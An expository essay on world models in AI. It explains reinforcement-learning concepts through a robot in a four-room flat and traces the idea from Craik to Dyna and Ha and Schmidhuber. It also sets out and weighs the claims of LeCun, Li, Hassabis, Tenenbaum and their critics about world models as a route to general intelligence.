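# World models as a route to general intelligence: the claim, the competing definitions and the tests

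## Agents, environments and the idea of an internal model

In artificial intelligence, a world model is, loosely, something inside a system that represents part of its environment. The term covers a robot's learned predictor of what its own movements will do, patterns of activity inside a chatbot that track the pieces on a game board, and programs that produce video scenes a user can walk around in. Many researchers believe that a machine needs some kind of world model to become generally intelligent. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* (2025) lists Yann LeCun (then at Meta), Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Yoshua Bengio of the Quebec institute Mila among them. Researchers agree on little beyond that, and Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, finds the term used so inconsistently that newcomers struggle to follow the literature.

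Most of the dispute relies on a few concepts from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act by trial and error. One example can introduce them.

### A robot in a four-room flat

An agent is anything that takes in information and uses it to act, and its environment is whatever it acts on. For example, the agent could be a wheeled robot and its environment a flat with four rooms in a ring: hall, kitchen, study, bedroom, and back to the hall. Open doorways connect neighbouring rooms, except for the hall and the bedroom, which have a door between them that sometimes sticks. The robot is in the hall and its charger is in the bedroom.

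A state is a description of the environment at one moment that is sufficient for predicting what follows. If the door sticks purely at random, the robot's current room is enough to serve as the state, because knowing where the robot was earlier would not improve any forecast. An action is one of the things the agent can do at each step. In the hall, the robot can push the bedroom door or take the longer route through the kitchen. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, such as "always push when in the hall".

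The transition function is the rule that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. Its usual notation is P(s' | s, a), the probability of arriving in state s' given that the agent was in state s and took action a. If the door sticks on one push in five, then

P(bedroom | hall, push) = 0.8
P(hall | hall, push) = 0.2

and the kitchen and the study get probability 0. A complete transition function has a row like this for every pair of state and action.

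A robot that has these numbers can compare routes without moving. Let C be the number of moves it should expect to make if it keeps pushing until the door gives way. Each push costs one move and, with probability 0.2, leaves the robot where it started, so C = 1 + 0.2C, which gives C = 1.25. The long way takes three moves, so pushing is better. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, give the general form of this sum, in which V(s) is the value of being in state s and acting as well as possible from then on:

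V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s' | s, a) V(s') ]

Here R(s, a) is the immediate reward for an action, the sum runs over all possible next states, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. With a reward of −1 per move and no discount (γ = 1), the formula gives the hall a value of −1.25, the same as before.

### Hidden state and belief

An observation is what the agent's sensors deliver. So far, the robot's camera has shown everything that matters. Now suppose that on one day in ten somebody locks the bedroom door for the whole day, and that a locked door looks just like an unlocked one. The name of the room is then no longer a sufficient description, because the result of the next push also depends on the lock. The state now includes both the room and the lock, but the camera shows only the room. Researchers call such an environment partially observable.

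The robot can still learn about the lock by pushing. Before it touches the door, the probability that the door is locked is 0.10. A push can fail because the door is locked (probability 0.10) or because it is unlocked and happens to stick (0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18). After one failure, then, the probability of a lock is 0.10 / 0.28, or about 0.36. A second failure raises it to 0.74. The full set of probabilities that an agent assigns to the possible states is its belief, and the belief changes what the robot ought to do:

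| Failed pushes so far | Probability that the door is locked | Expected moves: push once more, then go the long way if that fails | Expected moves: go the long way now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 1.84 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 2.46 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 3.36 | 3 |

The best policy is to push twice and then leave through the kitchen. A fixed rule that maps the current camera image directly to an action cannot produce this behaviour, because the image is the same before every push. A robot following such a rule would either push a locked door indefinitely or never try it. Kaelbling and colleagues note that agents without memory tend to get stuck in such loops, and that adding some randomness to their choices helps only somewhat.

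A correctly updated belief is enough to avoid the problem, because no further detail about the past would help the agent choose better. Remembering only the most likely state would not be enough. After one failed push, "unlocked" is still the most likely state, as it was at the start, so a robot that remembered only that would keep pushing forever. The same calculation works for an agent that does not know where it is. In an example from Kaelbling and colleagues, there are four squares in a row. The third is the goal, and the other three look alike. The agent starts in one of those three, with equal probability, and each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.9. If the agent moves east twice without seeing the goal, its belief assigns a probability of 0.736 to the easternmost square.

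*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, starts from this same loop of action, partial observation and updated belief, and argues that competent behaviour needs an internal belief because the true state is generally hidden. But the robot in the flat could follow the best policy just by counting failed pushes, without representing a lock or a probability. Kaelbling and colleagues themselves show that the solution to such a problem can sometimes be reduced to a controller with a small, fixed memory. Hidden state does force an agent to remember something, but how much of that memory should be called a model is a separate question.

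### Learned models and imagined steps

A real robot receives raw sensor data, not the name of the room or a table of probabilities. A modest colour camera produces some 900,000 numbers per frame, most of which describe details such as wallpaper and lighting. A neural network can compress each frame into perhaps a few dozen internal numbers, called a latent representation. Training determines what these numbers encode. Engineers don't assign any of them to the door, so researchers have to investigate separately whether any of them tracks it.

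Another network can learn to predict the next latent representation from the current one and an action, serving as a learned substitute for the transition function. Repeatedly feeding its prediction back in with a new action produces a rollout, which is a sequence of predicted states. Oh uses "trajectory" for sequences that an agent has actually experienced and "rollout" for imagined ones. Errors accumulate in rollouts. If each predicted step has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, a twenty-step rollout has only about a 36% chance of being entirely right.

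A model-based agent chooses its actions using an explicit predictor of their effects. In the hall, a model-based robot simulates both routes and compares them. A model-free agent has no such predictor. In the simplest case, it keeps a score for each action in each state, adjusts the scores after every trip, and takes whichever action scores highest. After enough trips, the two robots may behave identically until something changes. If the owner moves the charger to the kitchen, the model-based robot can still use its model of how the rooms connect and needs only the new goal. The model-free robot has to relearn its scores, because they all concern reaching the bedroom. Oh treats this kind of reuse as a key advantage of learning how the world works separately from deciding what to do.

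Developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots, to predict the next token in a text, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. The network reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training then adjusts the network to reduce a penalty, usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next. If the text runs "The robot pushed the door, but it was stuck" and the network gave "stuck" a probability of 0.25, the penalty is 1.39; at 0.9 it would have been 0.11. Developers usually add further training on human judgments and on tasks with checkable answers. To write, the system picks a token according to its probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. This is much like a rollout, but the sequence consists of words about the flat rather than states of the flat. One of the main disagreements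 about world models is whether a network that predicts such words well must also come to represent the door.

### From Craik's small-scale model to learned predictors

The idea of an internal model is older than artificial intelligence. In *The Nature of Explanation*, the psychologist Kenneth Craik (1943) proposed that an organism carries in its head a "small-scale model" of external reality and of its own possible actions, which lets it try out alternatives before committing to one. He split the process into three steps: translating outside events into symbols, working from those symbols to others, and translating the results back into events. His favourite examples were machines, such as Kelvin's tide predictor. This set of pulleys on levers looks nothing like the sea, but it adds up oscillations in the way the tide does and so gives the height of the water at any moment. Craik considered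 it a model because it works in the same way as the process it imitates, in the respects that matter at the time. He offered all this as a hypothesis, called the physiological evidence scanty, and expected any working model to break down somewhere.

Other fields reached similar ideas independently. *Business World Model* (Pang and Sayama, 2026) lists, among others, Edward Tolman's 1948 argument that rats in mazes rely on something like a map, and Conant and Ashby's 1970 Good Regulator Theorem in control theory. In early AI, programmers wrote the models by hand. STRIPS, a planning program that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson published in 1971, described each action by its preconditions and effects. For the flat, the action "go from hall to bedroom" would require the robot to be in the hall and the door to be open, and its effect would be to put the robot in the bedroom. The program then searched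 for a chain of actions leading to the goal. Unlike in modern usage, a "world model" in STRIPS was the description of a single situation, which this vocabulary calls a state. The knowledge of what actions do was in the separate list of actions.

Hand-written models worked in small, tidy settings. SHRDLU, a program from the late 1960s, used one to answer questions about blocks on a table. Such models did not scale to realistic settings, as Quanta Magazine recounts, and by the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on them, arguing that the world is its own best model.

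Internal models came back into use when researchers let the machine learn them from experience. Richard Sutton described an architecture for this, Dyna, in papers from 1990 and 1991. A Dyna program alternates between real and imagined steps. In a real step it acts, records in its model what happened, and adjusts its estimates of how good each state or action is. In an imagined step it picks a state and an action, uses the model to predict what would follow, and adjusts its estimates in the same way. The learning rule is model-free, and the model generates extra experience to learn from, so the distinction between model-based and model-free methods is less sharp than the names suggest.

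Sutton, in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, tried this on a maze of 6 by 9 squares, with 0, 10 or 100 imagined steps for every real one. With 100, the program was generally following the shortest path by its fourth trip. Without imagined steps, each trip extended the program's knowledge back by only one square, so halfway through the second trip it had learned only the last move before the goal. By the same point, the program with 100 imagined steps had worked out good moves for much of the maze.

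In a further experiment, Sutton blocked the short path after 1,000 steps and opened a longer one. The version of Dyna from the first experiment received almost no reward from then on, although it had a world model and took ten simulated steps for every real one. Two versions with a different learning rule found the new route after about 800 steps. When Sutton instead opened a shortcut and left the old route in place, only the version with a built-in bonus for trying actions it had not tried lately found the shortcut. An agent can therefore plan with a learned model and never detect that the model is out of date. Sutton acknowledged that his mazes were small enough to store in tables and that his programs always knew their exact state.

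Jürgen Schmidhuber's work of the same year dealt with hidden state. In *Deep Learning*, a retrospective on his own research, Schmidhuber (2019) describes a pair of recurrent neural networks, whose feedback connections can carry information from one moment to the next and so serve as memory. One network, the controller, chose the actions. The other, which he called the world model, learned to predict what the controller would sense as a result, including pain and reward signals, and the controller used these predictions to plan. Since the world model started out untrained, Schmidhuber had the controller run what amounted to experiments by seeking out actions whose results the model predicted badly.

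He presents this as the origin of much that followed, and recurrent networks did extend earlier neural predictors that assumed a fully visible environment. But others were pursuing the idea at the time. *Planning with an Adaptive World Model* (Thrun, Möller and Linden, 1990) also built a model through interaction with an unknown environment and used it to plan, on a robotics task and on balancing a pole. The term's current popularity owes more to *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), which trained an agent entirely inside its own learned model.

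### What "general intelligence" means

In this debate, general intelligence usually means competence across many tasks, including new ones, with little extra training. Oh describes it in nearly the same way, as using prior knowledge to handle novel tasks efficiently. A robot with a perfect policy for reaching one charger in one flat does not qualify, but a robot that could fetch the post on request in a stranger's flat, after a few minutes of looking around, would come closer. The term has no set threshold, and people who use it seldom specify how many tasks or how little extra training they mean.

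This notion of general intelligence has the advantage of describing only what a system can do and what resources it needs. If "general intelligence" meant planning with an internal model, the claim that it requires a world model would be true by definition, and no experiment could test it. Oh introduces the notion while arguing that reinforcement learning tied to a single task falls short of it. That seems right, because a learner that must start from scratch whenever the charger moves is not general. Whether an explicit predictor is the only way to fix this is a separate, empirical question.

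## The claim that world models lead to general intelligence, and its premises

Yann LeCun's case for world models starts by comparing how people and machines learn to drive. A teenager who has never driven can learn in about 20 hours, while the best automated driving systems of 2022 needed millions or billions of labelled examples and still drove less reliably. In Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), LeCun argues that the teenager learns faster because they already know a great deal about how the world works. Someone who knows that snow is slippery, for example, can foresee a skid without ever having driven on snow. LeCun proposed that the ability to learn internal models of how the world works "may be the key" to human-level AI.

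LeCun has since put the point more firmly, saying in the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) that any intelligent system needs a representation of reality from which it can make predictions, possibly including the effects of its own actions. Brodsky, in *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, quotes him as saying, "We're never going to get to human-level intelligence by just training on text."

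Put together, these statements amount to an argument with three premises:

1. Any generally capable agent must have a world model (the necessity premise).
2. Systems trained mainly on text cannot acquire an adequate world model (the language premise).
3. Deliberately building and training world models will yield more general agents (the construction premise).

The first two premises imply that systems trained mainly on text will never be general. They don't imply that any other approach will succeed, and only the third premise describes one that might. Many current chatbots also learn from images, audio and video, so the first two premises, even if true, don't show whether those systems can become general.

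The argument also works only if "world model" means the same thing throughout. Suppose a general agent needs only some internal encoding of its surroundings, while text-trained systems lack an explicit predictor of what actions do. The first two premises could then both sound true, each using a different meaning of "world model", even if a text-trained system had everything that generality requires.

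### Accepting some premises and rejecting others

The three premises often appear together, but each can be true or false without the others. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, rejects the language premise. He calls text "a projection of the world" and says that a large network trained to predict the next word learns a world model (quoted in oook.info's *'world model' in AI*). Someone who agrees with him can still hold that general intelligence requires a world model, but would see no need for a separate programme to build one, because they think training on text already produces it.

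Angjoo Kanazawa, a computer scientist at Berkeley, takes a position in between. She tells Scientific American's *The next AI revolution could start with world models* that language models in a way already have a very good world model, although researchers do not understand how it works. She also thinks that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is impossible until a system can take in a continuous stream of input, update its understanding and act accordingly. On her view, a world model that stays fixed after training is not enough. Sutton's maze programs had a similar problem when he blocked a path and they kept planning with a model that showed it as open.

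One can also accept the language premise and reject the necessity premise, as Rodney Brooks's view that the world is its own best model suggests. A follower of Brooks could agree that chatbots lack an adequate world model but hold that a capable robot would not need one if it could keep observing its surroundings. An engineer might accept only the construction premise, regarding world models as one effective way to make agents more general without ruling out others.

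Supporters also differ over how much a world model would achieve. The weak version of the claim treats it as one of several ingredients of general intelligence, while the strong version holds that it is the missing ingredient and that a machine with a good one would need little else. *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026), a Chinese adaptation of an English-language feature, reports both views. Danijar Hafner, who led work on Google DeepMind's Dreamer 4 agent, holds that a system able to represent the rules of how the world works would already be very close to AGI, because that ability amounts to understanding. LeCun calls the world model only one part of a complete system, though a key one.

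An agent that had an excellent world model but still coped badly with new tasks would refute the strong version without counting against the weak one. The robot in the four-room flat is a small example, since a perfect transition function for its own rooms would not help it in another flat. A defender of the strong version would reply that the robot's model is too narrow, and that a model of flats in general would not have this problem. This reply is reasonable, but it changes the requirement from having a world model to having a broad one that the agent can extend. Hafner himself names temporal abstraction as a gap in current systems, meaning the ability to foresee how events will unfold over long periods and not just in the next fraction of a second.

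### LeCun's 2022 architecture

The most detailed plan for building such a system is still LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), published while he was chief AI scientist at Meta. The paper does not report a finished system. Wollowski's lecture slides of the same title (2024) quote LeCun's description of it as a position paper about machines that learn more like animals and humans, can reason and plan, and act on intrinsic objectives.

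The design has six modules. The table follows Meta AI's description and adds what each module might do for the robot in the flat.

| Module | Job in the design | For the robot in the flat |
|---|---|---|
| Configurator | Prepares the other modules for the task at hand | Sets perception to register doors and ignore wallpaper |
| Perception | Estimates the current state of the world from sensor data | Yields "in the hall, bedroom door shut" |
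| World model | Estimates what perception leaves out and predicts plausible future states | Estimates whether the door is locked and what a push would do |
| Cost | Computes a single number for how bad a state is | Gives an empty battery a high number |
| Actor | Proposes sequences of actions and improves them | Weighs pushing against the kitchen route |
| Short-term memory | Stores current and predicted states with their costs | Keeps the estimate about the lock between pushes |

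The world model estimates the present state of the world, including the parts that the sensors miss. It also predicts what would happen without intervention and what would follow from actions that the actor proposes. Because the world is not fully predictable, the model must be able to represent several possible outcomes. Meta AI gives the example of a driver who slows down before a junction in case another car fails to stop.

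The cost module has two parts, the intrinsic cost and the critic. The intrinsic cost cannot change through training and covers immediate harms such as damage to the agent, wasted energy or the violation of built-in limits on behaviour. The critic learns to predict future intrinsic cost, roughly as V(s) predicted future rewards in the flat example. The agent therefore works out how to avoid what its designers have defined as bad for it.

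To choose an action, the system runs its modules in a loop. Perception, with the world model's help, supplies an estimate of the present state, s₀. The actor proposes a sequence of actions a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on. The world model f predicts the state that would follow each action, and the cost module C scores the predicted states:

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ, zₜ)
total cost = C(s₁) + C(s₂) + … + C(s_T)

The variable z represents whatever the current state and action don't determine, such as whether the door will stick. Different values of z give different scenarios. The actor adjusts the actions to lower the total cost, and the agent carries out only the first action, then repeats the process with new observations. Engineers call this procedure model-predictive control and have long used it with models they wrote themselves.

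LeCun wants every module to be differentiable, meaning that an algorithm can calculate how a small change in a module's input would change its output. The actor then does not have to try action sequences at random. Suppose the robot is 3 metres from the charger, and its world model predicts that it will move 2a metres when the motors run at setting a. If the cost is the square of the remaining distance, it equals (3 − 2a)². At a = 1 the cost is 1 and its slope is −4, so a higher setting would lower it. Raising a by a tenth of the slope's size gives a = 1.4 and a cost of 0.04. The system has improved its plan before the robot moves. But this calculation depends on the prediction of 2a metres. If the floor has a thick carpet and the robot moves only a metres, it will stop well short, and it will find this out only by looking again after the first action.

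Planning in this way becomes impractical if the system has to predict every detail over a long period. LeCun therefore proposes stacking predictors at several levels of abstraction. In Meta AI's example, an observer can predict that a cook making crêpes will fetch flour, milk and eggs, mix them, and ladle batter into a pan, but can't predict the path of the cook's hands more than a moment ahead. The upper level therefore plans a series of subgoals, such as having the ingredients properly mixed, and the lower level looks for movements that achieve each one. LeCun also wants the system to predict abstract representations rather than pixels, using a method called joint-embedding prediction. The system would learn mostly by watching, for instance from video, and less often by acting.

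Meta AI's account acknowledges that it leaves open how to train the critic, how to build and train the configurator, and how to use the short-term memory, and it offers no guarantee of success. The gap around the configurator matters most for the claim about general intelligence, because the configurator lets one set of modules serve many different tasks. If the plan worked, a good part of the resulting generality would come from a component that the proposal hardly specifies. The design supports only the weak version of the claim, since it combines the world model with five other modules. Meta AI still calls the world model the centrepiece and says that training world models is arguably the main challenge for AI over the coming decades.

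### Li, Hassabis and Tenenbaum

Fei-Fei Li is a Stanford computer scientist who built ImageNet, a labelled image collection that helped to start the present era of AI, and she now runs the company World Labs. In her November 2025 essay *From Words to Worlds*, she describes language models as "wordsmiths in the dark", eloquent but without experience of the physical world. She thinks they lack spatial intelligence, the ability people use to park a car or catch a set of keys. She reports that the best models that handle both images and text rarely beat chance at estimating distance, orientation and size. She writes that building machines with spatial intelligence requires world models.

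Li lists three capabilities that a world model must have. It must generate worlds that are consistent in appearance, geometry and physics. It must accept many kinds of input, from text and video to gestures. And when the input includes an action, it must output the next state of the world. The third capability resembles the predictor in LeCun's design. The first is an added requirement, since LeCun's world model never has to produce anything a person could look at.

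Her goal also differs from his. The essay is about spatial intelligence, and its nearest applications are tools for film-makers, game designers and architects, with robotics further off. *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief that Li co-wrote the following summer, calls world models "one technical pathway" to spatial intelligence. The essay makes the stronger claim that they are required. The brief's wording alone does not support the necessity premise.

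Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supports world models without breaking with the mainstream approach. TeamDay's *Demis Hassabis*, a summary of a podcast interview, calls them his longest-standing passion. In it, he grants that language contains more about the world than linguists had expected, but says that text cannot capture spatial dynamics, intuitive physics or the experience of moving and sensing. His favourite evidence is Google's video generator Veo 3, which he says in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026) has learned some intuitive physics from a few billion videos, including how liquids flow and how objects cast shadows.

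Hassabis has no doubt that foundation models, the large networks behind today's chatbots and video generators, will form the backbone of any future AGI. He considers it an open empirical question whether making them bigger will be enough, and would not be surprised if a few more breakthroughs were necessary. So he accepts a mild form of the language premise, about text alone, and expects the solution to come from extending current systems. He says those systems still lack true creativity and consistency across tasks. In an interview transcribed in Versolexis' *Why AGI is bigger than the industrial revolution*, he also names the ability to go on learning after training. A better model of physics would not obviously supply any of these, which again fits the weak claim better than the strong one.

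Hassabis and LeCun disagree about the word "general". Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind, and he considers the brain extremely general because minds that evolved for hunting and gathering went on to invent science. LeCun replies that human intelligence is highly specialised, and points out that a $30 gadget can beat a person at chess. He prefers the term "advanced machine intelligence" for the kind of intelligence found in animals and humans. Both men appeal to the "no free lunch" theorems, a family of results in learning theory which imply that no learning method can be best at every possible task. Hassabis concludes that even a general system must specialise to some degree, while LeCun concludes that the word "general" should be dropped.

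This dispute hardly affects the argument. LeCun says in the same interview that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains. He values world models because they let an agent plan in situations it has never faced before, an ability close to what most people in this debate mean by general intelligence.

Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, agrees with LeCun about the goal but disagrees about how to reach it. In *Language Is Not All You Need* (2026), he writes that intelligence starts with the capacity to model a changing world, infer its state and the likely effects of one's actions, and choose actions flexibly. He does not think this capacity emerges from learning to predict patterns in data, whether text, speech or images. He argues that brains have it from the start, which is why a mouse can find its way around new obstacles without a large body of training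 data, using a brain about a thousand times smaller than a human's.

Tenenbaum sees the uneven abilities of language models as a consequence of lacking this foundation. OpenAI's o1 model scored among the top 0.1 per cent of American high-school students on a hard mathematics contest but could not play noughts and crosses properly. A year later, in December 2025, GPT-5.2 had a perfect score on the same contest but scored below 75 per cent on one for third and fourth graders. These results are now a year or two old, and they show that the models' abilities are uneven more directly than they show why.

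Tenenbaum's alternative is to build the capacity in. The core of the system would be probabilistic programs, which are pieces of code that describe how a situation might have come about, including the chance events in it. The system would use them to reason back from what it observes to what probably happened. A language model would translate. In work by Lio Wong and others that Tenenbaum describes, the language model turns a sentence into such a program, and a separate procedure does the reasoning. The language model can be fairly small because it only has to understand the words. Tenenbaum says that the key pieces exist as small-scale prototypes and that the approach is well behind the industry's.

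LeCun and Tenenbaum both cite evidence from infants. LeCun points out that most six-month-olds do not yet know that unsupported objects fall, and that infants have learned it by ten months, partly by dropping toys from high chairs. Tenenbaum points to how much infants infer from little experience. These observations are compatible, because a child could be born with the machinery for building models and still have to learn about gravity. The two men disagree about how much of that machinery engineers must supply in advance. As 蒋 reports, Tenenbaum doubts that making learned world models bigger would reproduce the richness of human thought, and he thinks people switch between many world models depending on the task, rather than relying on a single one. He therefore accepts the necessity premise and much of the language premise, but not the construction premise as LeCun's followers usually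 understand it.

### AMI Labs and World Labs

Two of these advocates have started companies. *Should AI Learn to Dream to Achieve AGI?*, by digitaldisruptionchair, reports that Li and three colleagues founded World Labs in early 2024 and that the company raised $230 million that year. Its main product, Marble, turns text, images, video or rough layouts into explorable 3D scenes. According to World Labs' *Research & Insights*, the company released Marble to everyone on November 12, 2025, and added a programming interface that lets other software generate such scenes in January 2026.

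LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and co-founded Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI Labs) in Paris the next month. The company raised about $1 billion in its first funding round, which closed in March 2026. LeCun explained his reasons at a conference in Paris that July. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he called language models useful but not a route to real intelligence.

Neither AMI nor World Labs had shown anything close to a general agent by the autumn of 2026. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a digest of TechCrunch's reporting from September, quotes Michael Rabbat, who leads AMI's work on world models, as saying that the company is in a "research and building phase" and is not discussing products. It describes the uses of World Labs' Marble in games, film effects and robotics as demonstrations of capability more than focused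 products. Begeek's *World models* (2026) reports that even partners and suppliers sometimes do not know exactly what these firms are working on, and suggests that the secrecy may be meant to keep competitors away. In a brief that notes Li's position at World Labs, Zhang and colleagues write that a general-purpose world model able to support reliable planning across varied real environments is still a research goal.

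The funding reflects investors' hopes and is not evidence about whether the premises are true. It gives two of the best-known advocates a financial interest in the claim, although LeCun published his proposal more than three years before he had a company to promote. The two companies also have different approaches, so if one failed, the other's idea could still be right. World Labs sells generated environments, while AMI Labs is developing predictors that work on abstract representations and need not generate images.

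### Two complaints about the claim

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, objects that the idea is not new. "AI has been using world models since the 1950s," he told Brodsky, adding that several branches of the field depend on them entirely. He compared LeCun's suggestion to the discovery that mathematics could be useful for physics. Russell is right about the history, since planning programs such as STRIPS relied on explicit descriptions of situations and actions. But his objection has limited force against LeCun, because Meta AI itself wrote in its account of the 2022 proposal that the idea goes back many decades, and that the challenge is getting machines to learn such models from observation, without human labels.

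Russell's point counts more against the strong version of the claim. If AI systems have had world models for some seventy years and none was generally intelligent, then having a world model cannot be enough, and advocates have to say which kind would be. Russell argues that a simple, uniform model makes planning hopeless, because nobody could plan a holiday by working out 800 million muscle activations in advance. People manage, he says, by using many models at many levels, from large actions down to moving one finger. LeCun's stacked predictors are a response to this problem, but Russell doubts that learning from raw sensory data will produce the right concepts for the upper levels. Humanity took tens of thousands of years to get from images on the retina to Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism, and as of early 2025 he had seen nothing resembling that process in deep learning.

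Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute has a different complaint, about the term itself. In the English-language feature that 蒋 adapted, she says that "world model" has become a label for everything current AI systems lack, and that researchers have not established what such a model would need to represent or whether it would produce the flexible intelligence they want. Mitchell (2023) herself wrote in *AI's challenge of understanding the world* that AI systems seem to lack the rich internal models people use to predict the results of actions, plan in unfamiliar situations, and imagine how things might have gone differently. She still expects world models to bring real improvements, but she worries that if the term covers every shortcoming, the claim that world models are the missing ingredient becomes true by definition and gives engineers no guidance on what to build.

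Her own example is metacognition, a system's knowledge of what it knows and how uncertain its predictions are. She thinks current AI lacks it, and that whether a world model would provide it depends on how the model is built. LeCun wants something similar, and says future systems should predict how reliable each of their predictions is and try out actions whose results they are unsure of. An advocate can therefore count metacognition as part of a world model or as something separate. Whether a system without it supports the strong claim or counts against it depends on that choice.

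The critic Gary Marcus, who has long argued that AI needs explicit models of the world, says in *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* that he is not clear how LeCun defines "world model". But in his 2026 interview, LeCun says that a world model takes the present state of the world and an imagined action, and predicts the resulting state. This definition is precise enough to test, but Hassabis is praising something else when he admires the shadows in a generated video, and Kanazawa has something else in mind when she credits a chatbot with a very good world model.

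## A world model as a predictor of what actions do

In the dynamics sense, a world model predicts the next state of the environment from the present state and an action. LeCun's interview definition has this form, and so does most usage in reinforcement learning. In a Stanford lecture, Gu (2026) says, "World model is the 'model' in model-based RL." His slides also quote the computer-vision researcher Jitendra Malik, who would have kept the older term "dynamics model", which control theorists started using in 1960. Malik blames the newer name for much of the confusion about definitions.

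### How good the approximation must be

Definitions in this literature usually describe the model as approximating the environment's dynamics, without specifying how closely. Without a limit on the error, any function that turns a state and an action into another state would qualify as a world model, including one that guesses at random.

Let P(s' | s, a) be the true transition function and P̂(s' | s, a) the learned one. A standard measure of how far they disagree about one state and one action is half the sum of the differences between their probabilities:

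d(s, a) = ½ Σ | P̂(s' | s, a) − P(s' | s, a) |

The sum runs over all possible next states. The result is 0 if the two agree completely and 1 if they have no outcome in common. A system has a world model with error at most ε on a set of state-action pairs if d(s, a) ≤ ε for every pair in the set.

In the four-room flat, the bedroom door opens on 80% of the robot's pushes. A robot that has seen it open 7 times in 10 will estimate 70%, so d = ½ (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. It expects to need 1/0.7 = 1.43 pushes, when the true average is 1.25. Both are well below the three moves of the long way round, so the robot still chooses the door, as it would with any estimate above one in three. A robot that had to book a lift for an exact time would need a better estimate. No single value of ε separates world models from everything else, because the tolerable error depends on what the agent does with the prediction.

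The states and actions a model covers matter as much as its error. Sutton's maze programs had an accurate model of the moves they kept making but a wrong one of the moves they had stopped trying. Anyone who claims that a system has a world model in this sense should therefore be able to specify the environment, the actions and the error.

The definition also concerns what happens when the agent itself acts, which can differ from what it sees when watching others. Suppose a housemate knows when the bedroom door is locked and never pushes it on those days. In recordings of the housemate, pushing opens the door 80% of the time. The door is locked one day in ten and the robot can't see the lock, so its own first push will succeed with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A predictor trained only on the recordings would give 0.8, which is too high. In a 2026 lecture at Brown University, LeCun made this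 distinction part of the definition by describing a world model as a causal model that predicts the outcome of an intervention on a system.

### LeCun's formula

LeCun published a formula for world models in 2024, which calio's blog post *world models* (2026) uses to organise the field. It has two lines:

h(t) = Enc(x(t))
s(t+1) = Pred(h(t), s(t), a(t), z(t))

The observation x(t) could be one camera frame. The encoder, Enc, is a trainable function that turns the frame into a representation h(t). The term s(t) is the system's running estimate of the state of the world, which can include things the current frame doesn't show, such as two earlier failed pushes. The action a(t) is one the agent is considering and need not carry out. The predictor, Pred, combines these into an estimate of the next state.

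As in LeCun's 2022 design, the latent variable z(t) covers whatever the other terms leave undetermined. For the sticking door, z can be a random number between 0 and 1, and the predictor returns "bedroom" if z is below 0.8 and "hall" otherwise. Drawing z many times reproduces the transition probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The formula and the transition function are equivalent, because the probability of a next state is the share of z values that lead to it.

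LeCun does not insist on probabilities, however. In his lecture slides *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), z can also sweep through a set of values, and the agent can plan for the average or worst case. In the hall, planning for the average case favours pushing. Planning for the worst case favours the kitchen route, because it assumes that the door never opens. Two robots with the same world model may therefore behave differently.

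LeCun's 2022 paper separates three sources of the uncertainty that z represents: randomness in the world, gaps in the agent's estimate of the present state, and flaws in the model due to limited data or computing power. In the flat, the door sometimes sticks at random, the robot doesn't know whether the door is locked, and on its first day the robot has little experience. More experience improves the model, and pushing the door helps the robot find out whether the door is locked, but the robot can't learn to predict whether it will stick on the next push.

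Removing the action and the latent variable leaves a rule that predicts the next observation from earlier ones. *Cognitively Inspired Energy-Based World Models* (Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues, 2024) counts such predictors, including language models and video generators, as world models. The dynamics sense is narrower and excludes a system that can predict how a scene will probably continue but can't compare the results of two actions.

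LeCun uses the term even more narrowly. In the Brown lecture he says that a world model should predict in an abstract representation space, should preferably be differentiable, and should not be a simulator, a digital twin or a video generator. These points are better read as engineering advice than as part of the definition, because the small table of probabilities for the robot's flat predicts what actions do but is neither abstract nor differentiable.

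### Learning a model and acting with it

Ha and Schmidhuber's 2018 system is still the easiest to follow because its parts are trained one after another. Calio's post describes the stages.

The system first learns to compress video. An encoder reduces each frame to a short list of numbers, called a code, and a decoder rebuilds the frame from that code. Training reduces the difference between the original frame and the copy. After training, the system can replace a recording of frames with a much smaller recording of codes.

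Second, a recurrent network learns to predict the next code from the current code, the action and its memory of earlier steps. It outputs a probability distribution made of several bell curves, so it can represent a door that will either open or stay shut without predicting an average of the two. The training loss is the same as for language models, applied to codes instead of tokens.

Third, a very small controller (867 adjustable numbers in the car-racing experiment) learns to map the current code and the network's memory to an action. An evolutionary algorithm tries many settings of these numbers, keeps the ones that earn the most reward and varies them. The recurrent network can predict the next code for any action, so this search can run entirely using the network's predictions.

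Ha and Schmidhuber did this for a game in which the agent must dodge fireballs for as long as possible. They used a parameter called the temperature to set how random the predicted codes were. At a low temperature, the controller found a way of moving that stopped the imagined monsters from firing. It survived for about 2,100 time steps in the model but only about 190 in the real game, slightly fewer than an agent moving at random. At a higher temperature, it could no longer rely on this flaw in the model, and survived for about 920 steps in the model and 1,090 in the game.

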